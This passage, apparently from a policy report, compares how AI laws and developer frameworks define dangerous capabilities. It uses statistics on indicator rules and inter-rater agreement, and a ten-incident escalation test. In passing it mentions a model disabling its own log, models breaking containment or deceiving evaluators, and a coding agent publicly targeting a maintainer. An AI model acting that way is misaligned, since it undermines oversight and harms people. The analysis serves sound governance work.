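| Evasion of control | Not listed separately | Listed | Listed | Listed, for the developer's controls |
| Unlisted dangers | Included if comparably severe | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

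Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) immediately criticised the closed list for leaving out AI-powered fraud. The list does omit it, but SB 53 also leaves out most fraud. It covers theft by false pretence only when the model acts without meaningful oversight and a single incident is enormous. The omission of chemical and nuclear weapons is harder to defend, since their harms can be just as sudden and severe. The draft is also narrower than Anthropic's own policy proposals. In June, Anthropic (2026) had recommended that developers test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

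Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the thresholds came directly from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. thezvi quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and objects that the Hugging Face AI security incident of the previous summer would have fallen below the thresholds. But Cimino also pointed out that the draft separately requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

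Cimino's defence supports the figures but not the word "imminent", which SB 53's definition does not contain. A model that could guide a group through a year-long weapons project might pose a foreseeable and material risk without posing an imminent one. A high threshold is easier to justify for a power to halt a model than for a duty to report on it, because a mistaken halt does much more harm than a mistaken report. But CNA describes a similar condition for reporting, under which independent evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an "imminent enumerated risk".

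There is still an argument for narrow powers. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act but allows that its restraint might make sense to someone who does not trust the executive branch. A closed list would similarly make it harder for an official to punish a company by inventing a new category of danger.

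### OpenAI's five criteria

A definition can exclude a great deal without containing the word "except". OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds only in what it calls Tracked Categories, and a capability belongs in one only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

- *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
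- *Severe*: the harm could reach the scale the framework covers, such as thousands of deaths.
- *Net new*: without frontier AI, existing tools (those of 2021, for example) could not produce the outcome at the same scale or cost, or for the same kind of attacker.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

Requiring all five criteria means tracking every risk except those that are implausible, unmeasurable, insufficiently severe, already achievable, or slow and reparable. The net-new criterion is less restrictive than it sounds. Experts could already make some biological weapons in 2021, but a model that let novices make them would still meet the criterion, because the comparison is with what novices could do in 2021.

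Measurability is the hardest criterion to justify in a definition of danger, since a capability can be dangerous even if nobody has a good test for it. OpenAI requires it because a threshold is of little practical use if nobody can tell when a model crosses it. The company has Research Categories for capabilities that do not meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, including help with nuclear and radiological weapons. It studies these without setting thresholds. A model that gave expert-level help with a nuclear weapon could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53 even though OpenAI has no High or Critical threshold for that capability.

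Tern's disabling of its log would fall under another Research Category, which covers undermining safeguards. If Tern were also High in biology, OpenAI would require its case for Tern's safeguards to hold up against this behaviour, but would not classify Tern separately for it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the current version, moves persuasion out of the framework altogether.

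### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, combines an any-indicator rule with an implicit exclusion. A model crosses the threshold for automated AI research through either substitution or acceleration. Substitution means that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Acceleration means that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, and that the doubling is plausibly due in substantial part to automated research or engineering, in a way that seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. A doubling without that plausible link to automation is excluded.

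Doubling the rate of progress means achieving in one year what would normally take two. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, giving 3 × 3 = 9 times as much "effective" scale. Two such years would give 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled rate is 81-fold growth in one year, not 18-fold. Even 40-fold growth would not be enough, because it is only about 1.7 times the normal rate (log 40 ÷ log 9).

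The requirement is even stricter if automation speeds up only algorithmic progress. If computing power still triples each year, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient for the total to reach 81, which means making three years' normal algorithmic progress in one year. This fits Anthropic's warning that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

A company's computing power might instead grow 27-fold in a year because it bought many more chips, while its algorithms improve threefold as before. Its total would also be 81, but the doubling would come from the chips. The attribution requirement sensibly excludes this case, since the threshold is meant to detect AI speeding up its own development. Most real cases would be mixed. A company might hire more researchers, buy more chips and hand much of its coding to AI in the same year. It would then have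 to estimate how much progress it would have made without the AI. Anthropic's baseline raises the same problem, because progress must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has observed over an extended period without them.

Anthropic sets a low standard of proof for attribution, which makes the threshold harder to evade. Someone who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that automation caused most of the doubling should still call it plausible. But the policy's summary of the same condition requires that the acceleration "likely relate" to automation, and a 30 per cent chance would not meet that standard. Two employees could therefore reach opposite answers by relying on different sentences on the same page. If a model crosses the threshold, it is "highly capable" in Anthropic's terms, and any heavily redacted risk report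 on it must go to an outside reviewer.

### What exclusions protect and what they let through

The strongest reason for exclusions is that almost any capable model can contribute something to a harmful project, for example by explaining how infections spread, translating a manual or tidying up code. If reporters had to flag every such model, officials could not tell from the flags which models were dangerous, and developers might remove useful medical answers that people could find in any library. Similarly, an attribution exclusion means a company does not have to report a catastrophe merely because someone involved used its model to write emails.

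The drawback is that a reporter has to judge what would have happened without the model, which nobody can observe. A controlled trial gives some evidence, but Tern's had only 24 volunteers. The developer usually knows most about the model, pays for the trial and has an interest in the result. It can influence that result without falsifying anything, by choosing what the comparison group may use. Tern's uplift, for instance, could have looked much smaller if the comparison group had a rival chatbot than if it had only the internet.

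Moving baselines have a worse effect over time, because small increases can add up without any model being flagged. Suppose that 15 per cent of novices can complete a dangerous task without AI, and that a developer must flag any model that raises success by at least 20 points. Four successive models raise the rate to 25, 35, 45 and 55 per cent. If each developer compares its model with the best earlier one, each model adds only 10 points and none is flagged, despite a total rise of 40 points. If developers had measured against the original 15 per cent, they would have had to flag the second model.

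OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology avoids this problem, and so does Anthropic's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, whose example baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But a model can exceed the tools of 2021 without exceeding the models of 2023, so the two baselines could lead to different classifications of the same model even if the thresholds were otherwise identical. Fixed baselines also become harder to test against as they age. A researcher in 2026 can keep volunteers away from chatbots but cannot give them the internet of 2021, and volunteers may have learned from AI before the trial began. In time, nearly every good model will beat an old baseline, and the flag will again be uninformative about any particular model.

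### Reporting the indicator and the exclusion together

Regulators could limit the abuse of exclusions while keeping their benefits by requiring developers to report every listed indicator they find and to state any exclusion as a reason for not flagging the model. At present, when a developer reports only "no dangerous capability", outsiders cannot tell whether it found no indicators or found many and decided they did not count.

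Parts of this approach already exist. SB 1047's June draft required a developer claiming an exemption to certify its basis under penalty of perjury. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents but requires them to describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows, and to keep the unredacted version for five years. It has no matching rule for exclusions. Anthropic comes closest to such a rule by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on a comparison with competitors to justify going ahead, it must also publish what it knows about them and how the comparison affected its assessment.

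The approach would make Lind's and Okoro's reports on Tern much more alike. If the framework listed both biology tests as indicators, both reports would give the written score and the trial result. Okoro would then add that the availability exclusion applies because the facts are in published papers, while Lind would add that it does not apply because the corrections are not in those papers. Their final classifications would still differ, but an official could ask for the corrections and compare them with the papers. If a better comparison group became available, anyone could recalculate the uplift without relying on Okoro's original judgement.

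The official would also need a rule for cases where it is unclear whether an exclusion applies. The safer rule is to apply an exclusion only if the developer can show that it holds, since the developer has the best access to the evidence. This would produce some false alarms, especially when a trial is too small to establish a baseline.

The approach works less well for some exclusions. If a risk comes from lawful federal activity that is classified, a developer may be unable to say so publicly and would have to give that reason to an official with the right clearance. Describing an indicator in detail could also help an attacker. And if the list of indicators were too broad, developers would overwhelm officials with harmless findings, each with a standard excuse attached. Drafters would have to limit the list to results that deserve attention, which means making some exclusions in advance.

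Closed lists are the hardest case, because a developer has nothing to report about a danger it never tested for. Under a list like the one in Anthropic's draft, a company could truthfully report no indicators for chemical weapons because it had not looked. OpenAI's Research Categories partly address this, since the company commits to studying the capabilities in them and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. A reporting form could go a little further by requiring developers to name each serious danger they considered but did not test for, and to say why.

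## How each rule changes errors and agreement

Adding an exclusion, or otherwise making a definition harder to satisfy, prevents some false alarms but causes some misses. Medical statisticians have worked out how to count both kinds of error, because doctors often have to combine results from several imperfect tests.

### Sensitivity and specificity

A test's sensitivity is the share of dangerous models it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless models it clears. A test with a sensitivity of 0.7 misses three dangerous models in ten, and a test with a specificity of 0.9 gives a false alarm for one harmless model in ten. Both measures apply to a single indicator and to a whole definition.

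In a standard textbook, which *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* summarises, Pepe calls the any-indicator rule "believe the positive" and the all-indicator rule "believe the negative". The any-indicator rule misses a dangerous model only if every indicator misses it. If the indicators err independently of one another, the chance of that is the product of their miss rates. The rule clears a harmless model only if every indicator clears it, so its specificity is the product of their specificities. Under the all-indicator rule, the two calculations change places. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, give the general formulas for n independent tests. If s is the sensitivity of each indicator and c its specificity, they are:

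- Any: sensitivity = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ); specificity = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ
- All: sensitivity = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ; specificity = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…(1 − cₙ)

### Three indicators and a hundred models

Suppose, using invented figures, that a definition has three independent indicators, each with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. Under the "any" rule, sensitivity is 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973 and specificity is 0.9³ = 0.729. Under the "all" rule, sensitivity is 0.7³ = 0.343 and specificity is 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999.

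The next example adds an exclusion to the any-indicator rule. Reporters apply it imperfectly, so it removes 60 per cent of the false flags and 15 per cent of the true ones. Sensitivity falls to 0.973 × 0.85 = 0.827. The false alarm rate falls from 0.271 to 0.108, which raises specificity to 0.892.

The table shows what to expect if reporters apply these rules to 100 models, ten of which are dangerous. It also includes a compromise rule that flags a model if at least two of the three indicators are present.

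| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.973 | 0.729 | 0.3 | 24.4 | 28.5% |
| Any, with the exclusion | 0.827 | 0.892 | 1.7 | 9.8 | 45.9% |
| Two of three | 0.784 | 0.972 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 75.7% |
| All | 0.343 | 0.999 | 6.6 | 0.1 | 97.4% |

Under the "any" rule, most flags are wrong even though each indicator correctly clears 90 per cent of harmless models. Harmless models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one, so a modest false alarm rate produces more false flags than a high detection rate produces correct ones. If only one model in 100 were dangerous, fewer than 4 per cent of flags would be right. Nobody knows the true proportion of dangerous models for any of the capabilities companies test for, so a reader cannot tell from a flag alone how likely it is to be right.

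Adding indicators makes this worse. With ten such indicators, the "any" rule would flag 65 per cent of harmless models, because the chance that none of the indicators flags a given harmless model is only 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35.

The any-indicator rule works much better when each indicator rarely gives a false alarm. Böttcher and colleagues combine three COVID-19 antigen tests. Their sensitivities are 68 to 75 per cent, about the same as in the illustration, but their specificities are at least 99 per cent. If the tests are independent, the rule catches 97.5 per cent of infections and falsely flags only 1.3 per cent of uninfected people. With those figures, nearly 90 per cent of the flags in the 100-model example would be correct. This is another reason to limit an any-indicator rule to indicators that are sufficient on their own.

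Allowing retests can change how a rule works even if its wording stays the same. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) studied 147 medical students in Heidelberg who had to pass three separate exams. Failing any one exam meant failing overall, so this was an any-indicator rule for identifying students below the required standard. The rule caught an estimated 82 per cent of them, but only an estimated 36 per cent of the students who failed were truly below the standard. However, students could retake each exam twice. They failed permanently only if they failed the same exam three times, which added an all-indicator rule within each exam. If students learned nothing between attempts, more than half of those below the standard would eventually pass.

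A developer could lower an indicator's sensitivity by rerunning its test after every positive result and flagging the model only if three runs in a row were positive. If the runs were independent, a sensitivity of 0.7 would fall to 0.343. A definition should therefore specify how many times a developer may run each test and require the developer to report every run.

### Requiring k of n indicators

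The two-of-three rule in the table is a k-of-n rule, which flags a model when at least k of n indicators are present. "Any" is the case where k is 1, and "all" is the case where k equals n. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes k-of-n rules for combining yes-or-no reports from sensors. The World Health Organization also uses a k-of-n rule, requiring at least two yes answers to four questions.

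If each indicator is present with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of a flag is the sum of C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j) for every j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j indicators from n. For two of three, this is 3q²(1 − q) + q³, which gives the sensitivity of 0.784 when q is 0.7 and the false alarm rate of 0.028 when q is 0.1.

When independent sensors are equally reliable, a k-of-n rule is the best way to combine their reports, according to *Theoretical Bounds in Minimax Decentralized Hypothesis Testing* (2013). The best k depends on how common dangerous models are and how bad each kind of error is. In the illustration, the odds that a model is dangerous start at 1 to 9. Each indicator present multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.1 = 7, and each one absent multiplies them by 0.3 ÷ 0.9 = 1/3. If exactly one of the three indicators is present, the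 odds become 7 to 81, a probability of about 8 per cent. The probability is 64 per cent with two present and 97 per cent with all three.

Flagging a model that has an 8 per cent chance of being dangerous makes sense only if a miss is more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm (81 ÷ 7 = 11.6). That ratio is easy to believe for a capability that could lead to thousands of deaths, so the any-indicator rule can be the right one even though seven in ten of its flags are wrong. The all-indicator rule is the best of the three only if a miss is at most about half as bad as a false alarm, which is hard to imagine for a biological weapon.

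*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that majority voting minimises errors for an odd number of independent, equally accurate judges when the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand. *Regret-weighted Bayes Fusion for Distributed Experimental Design* (2026) points out that it is generally not the best rule when the starting odds, the judges' reliability or the costs of the errors are unequal, and all three are probably unequal for dangerous capabilities.

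In this comparison, adding the exclusion is never the best choice, however bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is more than 12 times as bad, the plain any-indicator rule results in less expected harm than the rule with the exclusion, and if it is less bad than that, the two-of-three rule does. A more accurate exclusion could do better, but a drafter who wants fewer false alarms should at least consider requiring a second indicator instead.

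Rules can also treat strong and weak indicators differently. For the three antigen tests, Böttcher and colleagues examine a rule that counts a person as infected if the test with the fewest false alarms is positive, or if both of the others are. They calculate that this rule catches 84.6 per cent of infections, with a false alarm rate of 0.003 per cent. A definition of a dangerous cyber capability could likewise treat working exploits as sufficient and count high scores on easier tests only in combination.

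### How often two reporters agree

Two reporters may classify the same model differently even under a rule that makes few errors on average. Gonzalez (2022), in *Summary Intervals for Model-Based Classification Accuracy and Consistency Indices*, defines accuracy as the probability of a correct decision and consistency as the probability of making the same decision twice. If two reporters each independently flag a model with probability p, they both flag it with probability p² and both clear it with probability (1 − p)², so they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement is lowest, at 0.5, when p is 0.5, and rises towards 1 as p approaches 0 or 1, so a definition makes reporting more consistent by moving p away from 0.5.

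Suppose a reporter would judge each of the three indicators to be present in a borderline model half the time. Under "any", each reporter flags the model with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, so two reporters agree with probability 0.78. If an exclusion would clear the model but only half of reporters apply it, the probability that a given reporter flags the model falls to 0.4375 and agreement falls to 0.51, barely above the 0.5 expected from coin tosses. Agreement falls because reporters have discretion over whether to apply the exclusion. If every reporter applied it, they would all clear the model and agreement would be perfect.

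For a harmless model, the exclusion has the opposite effect. If reporters misread each indicator as present 10 per cent of the time, each reporter flags the model with probability 0.271 under the "any" rule, and two reporters agree with probability 0.60. If reporters correctly apply the exclusion to 60 per cent of these false flags, the probability of agreement rises to 0.81.

The next table adds the other two rules and a dangerous model whose indicators reporters recognise 70 per cent of the time. For that model, reporters wrongly apply the exclusion to 15 per cent of flags.

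| Probability that two reporters agree | Dangerous model | Borderline model | Harmless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Any, with the exclusion | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Two of three | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| All | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.998 |

The plain any-indicator rule produces more agreement about dangerous and borderline models than the version with an exclusion, but less about harmless ones. Which of the two produces more agreement overall depends on the mix of models. The two-of-three rule did well on errors, but it produces the least agreement of the four rules about the borderline model, because each reporter has exactly a 50 per cent chance of flagging it.

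The 0.78 agreement for the borderline model under "any" also overstates how closely the two reporters agree on the individual indicators. They would reach the same judgement on all three only one time in eight (0.5³). Most of their agreement comes from both finding at least one indicator, often not the same one.

### Cohen's kappa

Reporters can agree often just because flags are rare. If Lind and Okoro each flagged 3 per cent of models at random, they would agree on about 94 per cent of them. The statistician Jacob Cohen devised kappa to correct for this. Kappa is (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the share of cases on which two reporters agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged at random at their own overall rate. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

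Correcting for chance agreement moves two of three ahead of "all". Two reporters would agree on 64 per cent of the 100 models under "any", 92 per cent under two of three and 95 per cent under "all". The kappas are 0.20, 0.55 and 0.31. "All" has the highest raw agreement mainly because reporters hardly ever flag anything under it. When one reporter does flag a model under that rule, the other flags it only a third of the time, compared with 60 per cent under two of three.

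The Heidelberg exams show the same gap. Möltner and colleagues estimated that two equivalent sets of exams, without retakes, would give the same result for 94.7 per cent of students, but kappa was only 0.47. McHugh, in a guide for health researchers, recommends treating any kappa below 0.60 as inadequate. The exams and every rule in the illustration fall below that threshold.

Kappa, however, depends heavily on how common the flagged condition is. If only one of the 100 models were dangerous, agreement under the two-of-three rule would rise slightly, from 92 to 94 per cent, while kappa would fall from 0.55 to 0.16, even though the reporters would be equally skilled. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that researchers cannot reliably compare kappas across studies for reasons like this. If kappa is lower for biology than for cybersecurity,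 a regulator should therefore be wary of concluding that reporters are less consistent about biology, since dangerous biological capabilities may just be rarer.

Critics also object to how kappa models chance. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* explains that the calculation treats raters as if they always guess, which is unrealistic for experts, and that it tends to understate agreement on rare categories. McHugh recommends reporting both kappa and the percentage of agreement. For dangerous capabilities, it would help to add the percentage of one reporter's flags that the other reporter also raised, because this figure is easy to understand and the many obvious negatives do not inflate it.

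### Indicators that fail together

All the figures so far rest on the assumption that the indicators' errors are independent. In practice, indicators are often wrong in the same way. If a model refuses most biology questions, three written biology tests will all understate its ability.

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) shows how much correlation between tests can matter. It uses records of 1,309 patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. A single test had a sensitivity of 0.900 and a specificity of 0.901. If the two tests were independent, counting a patient as positive when either test was positive would raise the sensitivity to 0.990 and lower the specificity to 0.811. In the records, the sensitivity stayed at 0.900 because the second test also missed the one cancer that the first had missed, and the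 specificity was 0.864. The sensitivity figure is very uncertain because the data include only ten cancers, but correlation would make the sensitivity lower and the specificity higher than they would be if the tests were independent.

For two indicators with the same sensitivity s, the "any" rule has sensitivity 1 − (1 − s)² − ρs(1 − s), where ρ is the correlation between their results among dangerous models. This is the formula for independent indicators when ρ is 0, and it reduces to s when ρ is 1 because the second indicator adds nothing. Correlation among harmless models similarly raises specificity, so the "any" rule is less sensitive but gives fewer false alarms when the indicators are correlated than when they are independent.

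Böttcher and colleagues also give limits that hold whatever the correlation. For the three indicators in the illustration, the sensitivity under "any" could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1, and the specificity from 0.7 to 0.9. Under "all", the sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7. A developer therefore can't tell much about how well its definition performs from how well each test performs separately.

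The researchers found strong dependence in real data on nine antibody tests. On average, two tests both detected an infection 42 per cent more often than they would have if they were independent. For two tests with a sensitivity of 0.65 each, this would raise the chance that both miss an infection from 12 to 30 per cent. The "any" rule can reach the high end of its range only if the indicators fail in different cases. A drafter who already has three written tests would probably gain more from a trial on a version of the model that does not refuse than from a fourth written test.

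### Agreement without accuracy

Two reporters who never flag anything would agree perfectly but miss all ten dangerous models. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* uses "reliability" for agreement between raters and "validity" for agreement with a known correct answer. A high kappa is evidence only of reliability.

Reporters who share a mistake will agree more often than the formula p² + (1 − p)² predicts, which makes their agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine AI models from seven families. The models judged the relation between pairs of sentences, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent expected if the models had erred independently. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000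 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected from independent errors.

Kohli estimates that a panel of k judges is equivalent to k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

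*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern with 15 models. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average, and a majority vote scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. An authority that used several AI models to check developers' reports should not count each model's answer as a separate opinion. The same caution applies to human reporters who trained together or rely on the same guidance, although these studies did not test them.

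Studying the reports more closely also cannot reveal a shared error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for panels of judges that give numerical scores. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores and the disagreement between judges are the same as they would be if the answer really were that much better and the judges scored it without that shared error. Telling the two cases apart requires further assumptions or an outside measure of quality.

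An outside measure is hard to get for dangerous capabilities because nobody can let a novice finish a weapon to see whether the classification was right. A regulator could instead give reporters practice cases with known answers. For example, a developer could train two versions of a model, only one of which has learned a difficult but harmless laboratory procedure, and ask reporters which version can teach the procedure to a novice. Their answers would reveal errors that all the reporters share, at least for that procedure.

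## Evidence on how consistently hazards are classified

Those agreement rates were calculated from assumed probabilities, but researchers have also studied real definitions and real reporters. Most of the AI studies compare definitions with one another. The best measurements of how people apply a single definition come from public health and software security.

### Thresholds that differ between companies

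A company's choice of definition can determine how a model is classified before anyone exercises judgement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyber thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's High threshold depends on what a model can do. A model meets it by removing existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. Google DeepMind's only cyber threshold depends instead on whether a model's help with high-impact attacks would cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

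The same model can therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Suppose a model finds and exploits flaws in office routers without human help. A reporter could flag it under OpenAI's wording on the test results alone, but under Google DeepMind's would also have to estimate how many attackers would use the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would add to what they already cause. If criminals can already break into most of those routers with ordinary tools, the added harm may be small.

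Anterola and colleagues slightly overstate their point when they classify OpenAI's thresholds as specifying no comparison with a world without the model. The phrase "existing bottlenecks" implies some comparison with current practice, and OpenAI's net-new criterion compares whole categories of risk with the tools of 2021. But neither requires a reporter to estimate the harm a particular model would add.

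OpenAI's Critical threshold has no equivalent in the versions of the other two frameworks that Anterola and colleagues compared. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework had no higher cyber level in which to place a model identical to Astra. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, had no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 had named the automation of sophisticated, destructive attacks as a possible danger but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category. Anthropic continued to test for cyber capabilities, but version 3.0 did not commit the company to adding safeguards in response to any particular result.

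These differences come from a close reading of three documents, and nobody gave reporters at each company the same test results to classify. But even reporters who applied the documents perfectly would file different reports, so better training would not remove these differences.

A wider survey suggests that vague thresholds are normal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the process, and these four areas carry equal weight. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion if it does not mention the practice, 50 per cent if it addresses the practice moderately well but with important gaps, and 100 per cent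 if it meets the highest possible standard.

Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8; the median was 18. A framework combining the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on quantitative thresholds for risk. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much is meaningful, which is the problem Lind and Okoro had with "significant". OpenAI did better because its self-improvement threshold includes a number. No company defined the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity.

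Stelling and colleagues also describe a definition that changed after a model had exceeded it. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them on cyber evaluations. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds, so a reporter who would have flagged Grok 4 under the draft no longer had them to apply.

The scores depend on judgement. One researcher scored three of the areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. Because the reviewers started from existing scores, their agreement is weak evidence that independent scorers would agree. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, 21 to 20, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Much of the difference between the two assessments arises because AI Lab Watch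 also considers practices outside the frameworks. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The finding about vague thresholds is more reliable than the rankings, since anyone can check whether a framework contains a number.

### A stress test with ten incidents

Definitions can also fail when people apply them to real events. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and reports a test of it on ten cases. The possible results are "escalate" (coordinate internationally), "alert" (share information or offer support) and "discard".

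An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

1. Was AI a cause, and with what confidence?
2. Does a scope exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Does the incident involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, or loss of the developer's control? If so, the assessor escalates it at once.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as one cluster.
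5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing it require cooperation across borders?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

Gomez and colleagues escalated five incidents, issued alerts for two and discarded three.

| Incident | Result | What decided it |
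|---|---|---|
| State-linked hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Users of Grok create sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate | Clustering, then severity |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate | Clustering, then severity |
| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Clustering, spread across borders and irreversibility |
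| Network of websites plants Russian disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | The same |
| Platform for AI agents exposes its database | Alert | Near miss |
| Coding agent publicly targets a software maintainer who rejected its work | Alert | A warning sign without severe harm |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israeli military uses AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
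| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn the authorities about a future school shooter | Discard | AI not a cause |

The result depended heavily on clustering the images, because an assessor who considered each one separately would have escalated none of them. At the peak, Grok's users were making about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues suggest that one image might rate only level 2 or 3, but that millions together reach level 4 or 5.

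Because of the order of the steps, a single judgement about causation could move the evidence in the ricin case from the lowest result to the highest. Help with a chemical or biological weapon leads to immediate escalation at the third step, much as one sufficient indicator would under an any-indicator rule, but the assessor has to establish AI's role first. Gomez and colleagues discarded the case because Indian authorities had disrupted the alleged plot, nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology. If another assessor had accepted a possible role for AI with low confidence, the case would have reached the third step, where the assessor might well have escalated it.

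The result of the military case depends on which law's exclusions the assessor applies. Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions of their own and defer to those in existing rules. The AI Act's military exclusion would remove the case. The exclusion for federal activity in California's SB 53 would not cover Israel's armed forces, so an assessor who used that law's exclusions would have had to continue to the next step.

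Some of the escalations are also open to dispute. The paper reports that, when assessed against numerical descriptions, the images and the psychological harm each reached level 3 in several categories of harm but level 4 in none. The procedure has no way of adding categories together, yet the results list both as escalated on severity. An assessor who applied the level 4 requirement strictly would probably have issued alerts instead, leaving three escalations, four alerts and three discards. It is also unclear which of the three conditions for immediate escalation the espionage campaign met, since the hackers were using the model rather than stealing its weights or building one of the listed kinds of weapon.

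Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns that lead existing rules to miss incidents. Many rules require confirmed harm, even when the developer sees only the dangerous event and the harm would happen elsewhere. Under most rules, each incident is assessed separately. Some legal tests are hard to apply, such as the AI Act's reference to infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights, which a developer would first have to translate into something it can observe. Finally, rules designed for events are applied to ongoing conditions. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This condition has no clear beginning or end, so an event-based rule applies either permanently or never. Gomez and colleagues would instead watch for abnormal changes in the rate. Tern's ability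 with viruses fits an event-based form badly for a similar reason.

The paper's account of SB 53 needs some correction. It describes theft of model weights as reportable if it results in death, bodily injury or property damage, and cites section 1107. In the enacted text that AGORA reproduces, that section belongs to the Labor Code's whistleblower protections. The definition that governs reports to the state is in the Business and Professions Code, and it covers theft only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A California State Assembly committee analysis has the same wording. A theft that caused only financial loss would therefore be a critical safety incident under the whistleblower provisions, but would not be reportable to the state under the category for stolen weights. The law thus depends more on confirmed harm than Gomez and colleagues suggest.

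They are right that only the provision on deceptive models applies without confirmed harm, but they leave out its exception for tests and its requirement of materially increased risk. They also present the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion as if these applied to the whole law, when a loss of control that injures one person is reportable without meeting either.

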